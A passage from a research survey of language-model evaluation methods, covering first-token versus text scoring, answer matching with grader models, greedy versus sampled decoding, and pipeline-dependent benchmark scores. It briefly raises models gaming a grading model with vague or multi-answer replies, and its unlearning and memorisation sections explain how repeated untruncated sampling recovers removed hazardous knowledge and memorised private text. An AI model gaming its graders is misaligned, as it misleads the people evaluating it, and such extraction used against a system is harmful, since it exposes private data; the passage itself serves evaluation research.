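Text had no such advantage for Mistral 7B v0.2, whose entropy after reordering was 0.52 under both readouts. This model usually starts with the option letter, so first-token scoring gives something close to its actual answer. In the first paper's survey questions, Mixtral's written answers were less consistent than its first-token answers. The evidence therefore favours text mainly for models whose replies don't begin with the answer.

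Refusals are harder to interpret. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, so it scores zero when graded on the text it writes. First-token scoring still gives it a score for these questions. The researchers count this against first-token scoring, and they are right if the aim is to predict what users will get. But a refusal doesn't show that the model couldn't identify the right option, so the zero would mislead an evaluator who wants to know what the model has learned just as badly.

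All these models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the larger Llama 2 models had much lower mismatch rates than the smallest. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for current models.

### Answering without seeing the options

Scoring a model's written answer to a multiple-choice question still has a weakness, because the prompt contains the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that such a test measures whether a model can tell a right answer from wrong ones, when most users want it to produce the right answer itself.

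The options alone can give the answer away. A small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 39% on MMLU after being trained to pick the correct option without seeing the question, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, where guessing gives 10%. In one chemistry question, nine options had a unit after the number and the correct one was 0 with no unit. The small model was trained to find such clues, and the paper acknowledges that a model shown the whole question won't necessarily use them.

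Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative. The model being tested sees only the question and writes a reply. A second model then receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and decides whether the reply means the same as the reference. This is easier than the task evaluators often give a "judge" model, which has to decide whether a reply is correct without a reference. A judge may need to solve the problem itself, while a matcher mostly has to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit.

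The researchers compared the grading methods using Scott's π, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of replies on which two graders agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance. If one grader marks a share p of the replies as correct, the other marks a share q, and m is the average of p and q, then P_e = m² + (1 − m)². Perfect agreement gives π = 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Correcting for chance matters because a careless grader can agree often. If 70% of replies are correct, a grader that passes everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its π is about −0.18.

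The comparison began with the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, because a program can check those answers by rule. The table gives each method's agreement with the program's grading of free-form replies from one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Free reply, DeepSeek-v3 matches it to the reference | 0.98 |
| Free reply, Qwen3-1.7B matches it to the reference | 0.97 |
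| Free reply, DeepSeek-v3 judges it without a reference | 0.72 |
| Tested model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Log-probability of each option's text, options not shown | 0.07 |

Judging the options separately gave the tested model a score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43. The two methods gave credit for different questions, which a comparison of the totals alone would not show.

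These figures don't settle the dispute with those who trust probabilities. Each method was judged by whether the model's free reply was right, which gives a built-in advantage to a method that grades free replies. The 0.07 for log-probability scoring means that it barely predicted which problems this model would solve in writing, but the probabilities may still have contained knowledge of mathematics. Chandak and colleagues similarly concede that multiple choice reliably measures how well a model does at multiple choice.

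No program can check the answers in MMLU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, so two of the researchers graded 800 replies on MMLU-Pro and 792 on GPQA-Diamond by hand. The replies came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The two then kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer, which left 493 questions on MMLU-Pro and 126 on GPQA-Diamond.

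On both benchmarks, the larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 matchers came close. Judges without a reference agreed less well with the humans, and multiple choice agreed even less. In more than 80% of their mistakes, the strongest judges accepted an answer that the humans marked wrong.

Changing the method also changed the ranking of the 17 models the researchers compared. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on the selected MMLU-Pro questions when they had to answer without answer options, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, perhaps because their developers had tuned them for conversation. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by over 20%, and the best models reached only 60%, so a benchmark that had looked nearly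 solved still had room to show differences between them.

Removing the options changes the task as well as the readout. The task becomes harder, and some models may be better at recalling an answer than at recognising one. Wang and colleagues' comparison isolates the readout better because it gives the model the same prompt both times.

Removing the answer options does not always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put one day's news questions to six models with and without options, giving 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 16–17% lower without options, and the drop ranged from 11% to 22% by model, but the ranking of the six models stayed the same. The number of models may explain part of the difference in results, because six models form only 15 pairs that could change places, while 17 models form 136.

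### When the grading model is wrong

Grading text with a second model adds a second readout, and the grader's mistakes affect the first model's score. Moroni, Gioffré and colleagues (2025) note that scoring can go wrong even when a model writes freely and then chooses a listed option.

Chandak and colleagues tested this objection by repeating their rankings with three matchers: DeepSeek-v3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B. The rankings differed, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and they saw no sign that a matcher favoured its own replies. They add that the method has become reliable only recently. When they used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, as the matcher, it agreed with human graders only about as well as multiple choice did.

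They did not test whether a model could game the matcher, for instance with a vague reply or several answers at once. This is a serious gap, because developers optimise for whatever score people publish. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice results, so that a model that does well only under answer matching arouses suspicion.

Agreement between graders is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the news study, three grading models gave the same verdict on 805 of the 850 items, but all three could have been wrong on the same items. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) identifies one source of shared error. Graders that rely on the reference alone tend to mark down a correct answer if the reference omits it. Averaging several such graders doesn't remove this error. The human graders of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond worked from the same references as the matchers, so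 their agreement with the matchers shows that the matchers compare answers well, but not that the references are right or complete.

Choosing only questions with one right answer reduces this problem, but it removed more than half the questions Chandak and colleagues started with, and those that remained came disproportionately from science and mathematics. For some tasks, comparing with a reference is the wrong approach. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, checking for the loop is easier than deciding whether the network has the same structure as a reference. Translations and summaries have too many good versions to list as references.

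A grader can repeat its verdicts without being accurate. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), graders reached the same verdict on a second pass 99.7% of the time with a reference answer and 97.3% of the time with only the question and the reply. This small difference is weak evidence of how often they were right in each case. Chandak and colleagues' results suggest that the reference affects accuracy much more than consistency.

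Comparing a grader's marks with human labels is more informative, and agreement can vary with the model being graded. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of text and images, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade all replies and compared 600 of the grades with human labels, 100 from each of six model runs. Agreement ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. If every disagreement went against the model, its score would be 12 points too low at 0.88 agreement and 2 points too low at 0.98. The errors may not all go one way, and the humans also tended to disagree with each other on the models where the grader did worse, which suggests unclear replies more than favouritism. A model that writes unclearly could still lose points for correct answers.

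Evaluators have adopted the method despite these problems. Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of current models, tests them on 1,000 very hard academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The models write open answers, and an "Equality Checker LLM" judges whether each one is correct.

### Reasoning models and closed interfaces

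First-token scoring is hard to apply to reasoning models, which write a long working-out before they answer, because their first token normally begins the working. An evaluator who reads the letter probabilities there learns what the model might say if it answered at once, which its developers trained it not to do. Forcing an immediate answer by skipping the working has the same drawback.

The evaluator could instead wait until the working is finished and read the probabilities just before the answer letter. But these depend on the particular working that the model happened to write. If x is the question, a an answer and z a working, the overall probability of the answer is

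P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(a | x, z), summed over every possible z

Suppose 70% of a model's workings conclude that Australia's capital is Canberra and 30% that it is Sydney. After a working that ends with "so the capital is Sydney", the letter for Sydney will have a probability close to 1. After most other workings, its probability will be close to 0. Neither probability shows the 30%, and there are far too many possible workings to add up their probabilities.

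Chandak and colleagues suggest that log-probability scoring may have done badly on MATH for a related reason, since it leaves the model no room to work towards an answer. Grading the text avoids this problem because the model can write out its working and the evaluator can mark only the conclusion. In its *GPQA Diamond* documentation, for example, Liquid AI describes having a model answer each question five times, each time writing a free response that ends with an answer letter. The scoring program removes the marked-off thinking and then searches the rest for the letter.

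Evaluators of commercial models may have to grade text because companies can withhold token probabilities. Two papers from September 2026 report that these probabilities were unavailable for models tested, and one also reports no control over temperature. Access can differ between models and companies.

When a company doesn't provide its model's probabilities, text is the only measure an evaluator can apply to both open and closed models, though this doesn't make it a better measure of what a model knows. If the company also doesn't let users set the temperature, the evaluator can't request greedy decoding or give two models the same setting, and has to grade replies sampled at whatever temperature the company chose.

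## The view that one output is not enough and the distribution must be measured

Evaluators usually grade one reply per question. The model could have written many other replies, and the graded one may be unusual. Researchers first argued about this problem in machine translation, where a sentence can have hundreds of acceptable translations, each with only a small share of the probability.

### The empty translation

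In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) measured how often beam search misses the mode in neural machine translation (NMT). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, so listing them all is impossible. An exact search is still feasible because the probability of a partial translation can only fall as it gets longer.

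The researchers first ran beam search and used the probability of the translation it found, say 0.001, as a threshold. Their program then explored the alternatives one token at a time and abandoned a partial translation as soon as its probability fell below the threshold. Whenever it found a more probable complete translation, it raised the threshold to that translation's probability. The most probable translation it had found by the end was the mode.

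They ran this search on 2,169 news sentences with an English-to-German translation system. BLEU measures how closely the output overlaps with a human translation, from 0 to 100.

| Decoding method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

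For more than half the sentences, the translation model's most probable output was empty, containing only an end marker. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search produced usable translations only because it failed to find the most probable output. A wider beam found it more often, but BLEU fell because the translations became too short. In a larger and better system, the most probable output was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

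This can happen because, by the chain rule, a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An empty translation needs only one token, the end marker. Suppose the marker has a probability of 0.001 at the start of the reply. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a probability of about 0.0008, so the empty translation is more probable.

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model. When they ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the original sentence, many of the most probable remaining translations were still less than half its length. Dividing the log-probability by the length, a correction evaluators also use to score fixed options, produced translations of about the right length. But exact search with this correction scored 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of plain beam search on the same sentences. They concluded that these systems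 needed some search error to work, which they considered highly unsatisfactory.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, accepted that the mode, which MAP decoding searches for, is often empty. But they disputed the diagnosis, arguing that a property of the mode need not be a property of the distribution. In the example above, the system could give 500 good translations an average probability of 0.08%. Together they would have 40% of the probability, and the mode would still be the empty translation, with 0.1%.

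Eikema and Aziz trained systems to translate German, Nepali and Sinhala to and from English. To examine the distribution itself, they drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from the model's unadjusted probabilities. They used sentences set aside from the training data as well as separate test sets. The test sets were harder for the Nepali and Sinhala systems because they covered different subject matter from the training data.

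| Result of 1,000 draws per sentence | Set-aside sentences | Test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Average total probability of the different translations drawn | 16.4–57.8% | German 6.9–9.1%, Nepali and Sinhala 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences for which the beam search output appeared at least once | 54.3–92.2% | German 44.3–49.3%, Nepali and Sinhala 4.8–8.4% |
| Sentences for which an empty translation appeared at least once | 7.2–29.1% | 2.8–33.3% |

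For sentences where an empty translation appeared, it appeared an average of 1.2 times in 1,000 samples. The beam search output was also rarely sampled, especially for Nepali and Sinhala. For 87.3% of the test sentences translated from Sinhala into English, all 1,000 samples were different, so no translation stood out as the model's answer. On the held-out sentences, the samples were also closer than the beam search outputs to human translations in length and word choice.

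A single sample, however, was usually a worse translation than the beam search output. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation, single samples averaged 22.4 on the test sets and beam search averaged 28.6. The systems must therefore have given a good deal of probability to poor translations.

Eikema and Aziz did not recommend publishing random draws. They recommended drawing many translations and choosing the one most similar to the rest, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. With S draws y₁ to y_S and a similarity score u, it selects the draw h with the highest value of

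(1/S) × Σ u(y_s, h), summed over all S draws

An empty translation resembles none of the others, so the method does not select it even when it is the mode. With 30 draws, the method averaged 28.8 on the test sets, about the same as beam search. It scored higher than beam search when translating from English into Nepali and Sinhala and lower in the other four directions, including both German ones.

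The two sets of measurements are compatible, because an output can be the mode and still appear only once in a thousand draws. Stahlberg and Byrne's criticism still partly holds, since an empty translation is never right and a good system should give it far less than one chance in a thousand. But the mode's BLEU score of 2.1 badly understates the quality of what the system usually produces. Eikema and Aziz accept that the mode makes sense as a prediction where probability is concentrated on one outcome, so their argument applies less to questions with one short answer.

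### Two models that change places

A single output can still mislead when each question has only two possible answers. Suppose model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half, while model B gives it 0.6 on every question. If each model outputs its most probable answer, A is right on half the questions and B on all of them, even though A gives the right answer a higher average probability (0.65 versus 0.6).

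| Readout | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 50% | 100% |
| Average accuracy of sampled answers | 65% | 60% |
| Majority of 25 sampled answers | 58% | 85% |

Greedy decoding gives model B a perfect score because the right answer is always slightly more probable than any other. Model A is the better choice for someone who asks each question once and receives a sampled answer, but model B is better for someone who can use greedy decoding, or ask repeatedly and take the majority answer. A researcher who uses a model to imitate a population of survey respondents needs the spread of answers, which greedy decoding discards.

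The ranking of real models also changes with the decoding method. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with the average score from repeated sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. The table shows the results for four small instruction-tuned models on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems), with sampled scores averaged over 128 runs.

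| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.9% | 81.0% | 55.5% | 36.4% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 74.5% | 73.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6% | 64.4% | 58.5% | 31.8% |

On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B is nine points ahead of the smaller Yi model under greedy decoding but about one point behind it under sampling. It is level with the larger Yi model under greedy decoding but nine points behind it under sampling. On HumanEval, switching from greedy decoding to sampling moves Llama-3-8B from ten points ahead of the smaller Yi model to four points behind.

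Song and colleagues give a less dramatic example from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests on which another model compares the replies with a baseline. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2-7B scored 23.7 and Llama-3-8B scored 23.5. Under sampling, they scored 16.1 and 18.4. The greedy lead is too small to mean much, so the result is better described as a tie under greedy decoding and a lead for Llama-3-8B under sampling.

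### How many samples to draw

An average over samples is only an estimate, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how its precision depends on the number of questions and the number of samples. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random selection from a much larger pool of similar questions and aims to estimate the model's average score over the whole pool.

Let x be the model's expected score on a question, meaning its average over endless attempts, and let σ² be the variance of a single attempt around that average. If answers are simply right or wrong, x is the probability of a right answer and σ² is x(1 − x). With n questions and K samples for each, the variance of the measured score is

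Var = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Var(x) reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. E[σ²] is the average randomness of its answers. Drawing more samples reduces only the second, while adding questions reduces both.

In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. The table gives the variance before division by n, and the standard error (the square root of the variance after division) for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

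| Samples per question | Var(x) + E[σ²]/K | Standard error with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1.58 points |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1.29 points |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1.12 points |
| 6 | 1/9 | 1.05 points |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 0.91 points |

Most of the benefit of repeated sampling comes from the first few samples. Asking 2,000 questions once each would give a standard error of 1.12 points, lower than the 1.29 points from asking 1,000 questions twice each. Repeated sampling is therefore most useful when the evaluator can't get more questions, as with a fixed benchmark.

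In the two-model example, the true difference under sampling is five points. With 1,000 questions and one sample each, the standard error of the measured difference is about 2.2 points. Ten samples per question reduce it to about 1.0, which makes model A's lead much harder to dismiss as chance.

Repeated answers to the same question don't count as extra questions. In Miller's example, an evaluator who treated ten answers to each of 1,000 questions as 10,000 independent results would calculate a standard error of 0.5 points. The correct figure is 1.0, because ten answers to one question provide no information about how the model would do on others.

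When a model answers in its first token, the evaluator can read the probability of the correct token, which is x, instead of sampling. This gives the same result as drawing unlimited samples, so measuring the distribution sometimes means going back to log-probability scoring. For models that write out their reasoning first, Miller recommends drawing enough samples to make E[σ²]/K small compared with Var(x). These samples also average over the different lines of reasoning.

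Lowering the temperature can also remove the randomness, but Miller advises against using it for that purpose. If x is again spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1 on a set of true/false questions, greedy decoding turns every x above 0.5 into 1 and every x below 0.5 into 0. The answers no longer vary between runs, so E[σ²] is 0, but Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is 1/4, the same as with one sample per question at temperature 1. The repeatable score therefore estimates performance on the whole pool no more precisely, and drawing more samples per question can't improve it.

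Lowering the temperature can also shift the score. If x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, its average is 2/3. Three quarters of the questions have x above 0.5, so greedy decoding raises the score to 3/4. Var(x) also rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

Miller makes an exception for evaluators who want to study the model at the lower temperature. If a product uses greedy decoding, the greedy score is the right one to measure, even though it is no less uncertain. The argument also depends on treating the questions as a sample. For someone who cares only about these particular questions, greedy decoding helps a great deal because it removes the remaining randomness.

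### Knowledge that survives unlearning

A precise average can still miss an output that matters even if it is rare. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private details or instructions for making weapons. Evaluators usually test it by asking about the removed material and grading the greedy reply. If the forbidden answer has a probability of 5% and another reply is more probable, greedy decoding will never produce the forbidden answer. But the chance that it appears at least once in 50 sampled replies is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

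Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested how much supposedly removed knowledge comes back under repeated sampling. They score each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals, and define their measure as the expected highest score among k replies:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k)]

When each reply either gives the answer away or doesn't, leak@k is the chance that at least one of k replies does, which is the same calculation as pass@k with leaks in place of correct answers. The researchers drew 200 replies per question. If c of them leak, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k replies that contain at least one leak:

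1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Using all 200 replies gives a steadier estimate than drawing k replies and checking the worst one.

The study used three benchmarks. TOFU has questions about 200 invented authors, 20 of whom the model has to forget. MUSE-News has questions about BBC news articles. The WMDP subset has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. When a model treated with the unlearning method BLUR-NPO was given a MUSE-News question about the new number of a Polish bus route, its greedy reply was an unrelated prayer. The most revealing of 64 samples from the same model gave the correct number, 669.

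The table shows the share of TOFU questions for which at least one of k replies contained the answer. The replies were sampled from a small Llama 3.2 model at temperature 1 with no truncation.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Unlearned with GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
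| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Unlearned with the researchers' own method, RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

LoUK looks better than BLUR-NPO on a single draw but worse after 128 draws. On MUSE-News, where the score measures word overlap with the correct answer, NPO's leakage rose from 0.23 to 0.94 and BLUR-NPO's from 0.12 to 0.79.

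The last row of the table shows that a high leak@k doesn't prove that a model still has the knowledge. The retrained model never saw the authors that the other models were supposed to forget, yet at least one of its 128 samples counted as a leak on 62.2% of the questions. It must have guessed, and in the worst of 64 samples it also gave 669 for the bus route. Comparing a model with the retrained one is more informative. With 128 samples, NPO's leak rate was 12 percentage points higher than the retrained model's, which suggests that some knowledge remained, while the rates for LoUK and BLUR-NPO were slightly lower.

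That baseline matters less to someone worried about harm, since a dangerous instruction is dangerous even if the model guessed it. But a person who receives 128 different answers needs a way to tell which one is right, which is easy for a password but may not be for an author's field of study.

Leakage also depended on the sampling settings. On TOFU, drawing more samples hardly increased leakage when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, because truncation removed the improbable tokens that begin a leak. When top-p was 1, more samples increased leakage even at temperature 0.2. A company could therefore reduce leaks through its own service by setting a low top-p, but anyone running an open model can turn truncation off.

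Repeated sampling did not recover knowledge after every unlearning method. On the biology questions, a model treated with NPO stayed at 26% accuracy, about chance, however many replies the researchers drew. It produced gibberish when asked to write its own answers, and it chose "I don't know" more than 90% of the time when that option was added. The unlearning had damaged the model's ability to answer, so the low score is weak evidence that NPO removed only the targeted knowledge.

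RULE, the method that did best on TOFU, applies the same idea during training. It repeatedly samples replies from the partly unlearned model, finds the ones that leak, and adds them to the material the model has to forget.

### Memorised text

Evaluators face a similar problem when they test whether a model has memorised its training text. They usually give it the beginning of a passage and check whether greedy decoding reproduces the next part exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how a single different token can make a model fail this test.

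In one example, Pythia 12B, an open base model, received 50 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 50. The correct token was the most probable one for the first 36 steps. At the next step it ranked second, so greedy decoding picked a different token and never returned to the original text. If it had picked the correct token there, every later token in the passage would have ranked first. Top-k sampling with k = 40 reproduced all 50 tokens with a probability of 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

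Hayes and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no result with two numbers, the number of attempts n and the probability p of at least one success. If a single attempt reproduces the passage with probability q, then

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

For the passage in the example, 14 attempts give at least a 90% chance of success. The evaluator can calculate q without making those attempts, by scoring the known passage as a fixed answer and applying the sampling adjustments. The researchers checked this calculation by drawing 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results matched.

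They then applied the measure to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were part of the models' training text. With Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the passages, while repeated sampling reproduced up to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Pythia 1B reproduced more passages than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but fewer under sampling with the same number of attempts and the same required probability.

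With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. To test this, the researchers measured how likely Pythia 2.8B was to reproduce emails from a 2007 spam collection that it had not seen in training. With 500,000 attempts, only 0.3% of the unseen passages had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. The comparison isn't perfect because the two collections contain different kinds of email, but the difference is large enough that luck probably doesn't explain most matches.

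Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk of extraction. It always reproduces a 50-token passage in which each token has probability 0.9, but a single sample at temperature 1 without truncation does so only about 0.5% of the time. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of passages with an even chance of appearing reached the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts. A company that limited users to a few samples could therefore have a lower extraction rate than its greedy test suggests.

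*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) used the same probability-based test on books. The test still required deciding how high the probability must be for a passage to count as extracted. Hayes and colleagues decline to set a general threshold because a risk acceptable for a common phrase may be unacceptable for someone's phone number.

### The case for greedy decoding

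Song and colleagues' results are also an argument for greedy decoding, because it usually gave better answers than the average sample. All seven models they tested on GSM8K and HumanEval scored higher with it, as did six of the seven on a corrected set of MMLU questions. The differences were often small for GPT-4-Turbo, which scored 84.5% with greedy decoding and 83.8% with sampling on GSM8K, but sampling lowered its HumanEval score by 5.5 points.

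The exception was AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended requests on which a model judges the replies. Sampling did better for six of the seven models, by at most 2.4 points, for Llama-3-8B. Song and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval's requests are simpler than those in other open-ended tests and that half of them ask for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard's involve code.

The sampled average may therefore understate what a model can do for someone who controls the decoding. In a long program, one improbable token can ruin everything after it. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a fatal mistake, a 300-token program would fail about 26% of the time from these mistakes alone. Greedy decoding avoids such mistakes, and a lower temperature makes them less frequent. Song and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, so their averages measure the models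 under fairly harsh conditions.

A single sampled run is a poor substitute for either readout. Yi-1.5-9B's HumanEval score varied by 27.5 points between the best and worst of the 128 runs. An evaluator who sampled once could have reported a score anywhere in that range, while greedy decoding would have given roughly the same score each time.

A correct greedy answer can be an accident. In one GSM8K problem, a boy's ten karate classes cost $60 in total, and his parents won't sign him up again if they end up paying more than $10 for each class he attends. The question is how many he can miss. The answer is four, because six classes at $10 each cost $60. Qwen2-7B answered four under greedy decoding, and Song and colleagues count this as a success for the method. But the model had calculated that each class cost $6, then subtracted that six from the ten classes. Of the 128 sampled answers, 89%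 were wrong, which describes the model's grasp of the problem better than the single correct greedy answer does.

*EVALOOOP* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger support for using greedy decoding alone. In its test, a model writes a program, describes it in words, and then writes a new program from its own description, repeating this for up to ten rounds or until a program fails its tests. Across 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the average was 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling, over five runs. Fang and colleagues suggest that programming leaves so little freedom that the most probable token is often the best one. They used greedy decoding for their main experiments because it gave equivalent results that were easier to reproduce.

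This looks hard to reconcile with Song and colleagues' losses of up to 27 points on HumanEval. The newer study used different models, many of them larger or more recent. Sampling settings may also matter, since Fang and colleagues' other temperature tests went no higher than 0.8. In those tests, their rankings of the 13 models barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.95 (1 means an identical order).

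The two averages could also match because some models gained from sampling while others lost. The near-identical rankings make large changes of this kind unlikely, at least at the temperatures tested. This is reasonable evidence that one greedy run per task is enough for choosing a programming model. It is much weaker evidence that one run is enough for testing memorisation or unlearning, because an answer that appears once in a hundred replies would barely change an average but could still expose someone's phone number.

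## The view that a score belongs to the whole procedure, and the evidence from answer extraction

People who trust probabilities, written text or repeated samples disagree about which readout best represents a model. A fourth view is that no readout produces a score that belongs to the model alone. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues defend this view in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, their 2026 audit of cybersecurity tests. They write the score of a model m on a benchmark b as

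S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))

The formula works from the inside out. D is the set of questions and reference answers, and P turns each question into a prompt. I is the inference step, where the model generates replies with a particular temperature, length limit and stop sequence (a string that ends generation when it appears). E extracts an answer from each reply and marks it, and A combines the marks into one number. The model is used only in the inference step, so changing any other part can change the score even if the model stays the same.

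Using the same settings for every model doesn't necessarily make a comparison fair. For example, a stop sequence that ends generation at the first line break can cut off a model that starts with a line of reasoning before it gives an answer, while leaving a model that answers immediately unaffected.

The view allows that some procedures are better than others. Marking a correct "10" wrong because a line break follows it is an error by any standard. Other cases are matters of choice. In one task in the audit, the model has to identify the group that carried out a cyberattack, and Qwen3.6 scores 32% if only the right group counts and 62% if related groups also earn credit. Berriche and colleagues list four such choices: how to extract answers, how to count unreadable ones, whether to give partial credit, and whether to compare log-probabilities or grade generated text.

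### What the documentation leaves open

The audit covered ten models and eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions. Six of the models were general, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and four were specialised for cybersecurity.

The researchers first tried to establish how each of the eight benchmarks was supposed to run. They checked nine settings per benchmark, 72 in total. The documentation and the released code agreed on only 28. The documentation left 36 undefined, and for the other eight, the documentation and the released material did not define the same procedure. No benchmark's documentation specified a stop sequence. Two evaluators could therefore follow the same documentation carefully and still run different tests.

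The paper for CyberMetric, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions, specifies sampling at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9 and top-k 50, but the released program doesn't set these values and in practice uses greedy decoding. Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, scored 17.2% with the program as released and 57.2% with the sampling described in the paper. Its mark changed on 274 questions for a net gain of 200, so 237 answers must have gone from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong.

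Song and colleagues found that greedy decoding usually scored higher than sampling, so a 40-point advantage for sampling is surprising. Berriche and colleagues attribute it largely to whether the model wrote its answer in the required format, rather than what it knew. They didn't measure how much scores vary when a model regenerates its replies, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

### Marking old replies again or generating new ones

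An evaluator can test the effect of a setting in two ways. Re-scoring applies a different extraction or marking rule to saved replies. The text is identical both times, so any difference in score comes from the rule. Re-generation has the model write new replies, which is necessary after a change to the prompt, the decoding method or the length limit. It measures the effect of the new setting, but the replies can differ in content, length and format at once.

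The table gives five examples from the audit.

| Benchmark and model | Change to the procedure | Score before and after | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | No newline stop sequence, higher length limit, reasoning removed before extraction | 0.0% → 85.9% | New |
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | Length limit raised from 5 to 16 tokens | 0.3% → 81.4% | New |
| CyberMetric, Primus-Merged | Greedy decoding replaced by the documented sampling | 17.2% → 57.2% | New |
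| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | Exact match replaced by prefix match | 0.3% → 80.0% | Saved |
| CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 | Unreadable answers counted as wrong | 100.0% → 0.2% | Saved |

Qwen3.6 scored zero because RedSage-Bench stops generation at the first line break, which came during the model's opening reasoning, so every reply was empty. The 85.9 points reflect three changes the researchers made together, not just the removal of the stop sequence. If they had removed only the stop sequence, the original limit of 100 tokens might still have cut off the reasoning.

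GPT-5.4's 0.3% on SecEval did not reflect its knowledge, because all 2,189 requests failed. SecEval limits answers to five tokens, but the service the researchers used to run GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16. The marking program searched the resulting error messages for answer letters, and a few happened to match.

The two scores for Primus-Merged on RedSage-Bench come from the same model output. Under exact match, "B" passes but "B, because the attacker needs a password" fails, while prefix match accepts both. RedSage-Bench reports results under both rules and under a third that searches for an answer letter, without naming any of them as official.

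The 79.7-point gap is far from typical. The choice among these rules changed the scores of eight of the ten models, but the median gap was only 1.3 points. The model with the largest gap appeared to know almost nothing under one rule and a great deal under another.

Another benchmark, CTI-Bench, extracts answers by a different rule from the one in its instructions. It asks the model to rate the severity of a software flaw by writing a standard code on the last line of its reply, but its extraction program takes the last such code anywhere in the reply. The two rules disagree on 30.4% of the replies where at least one of them finds a code. For Primus-Merged, they disagree on 96.5%.

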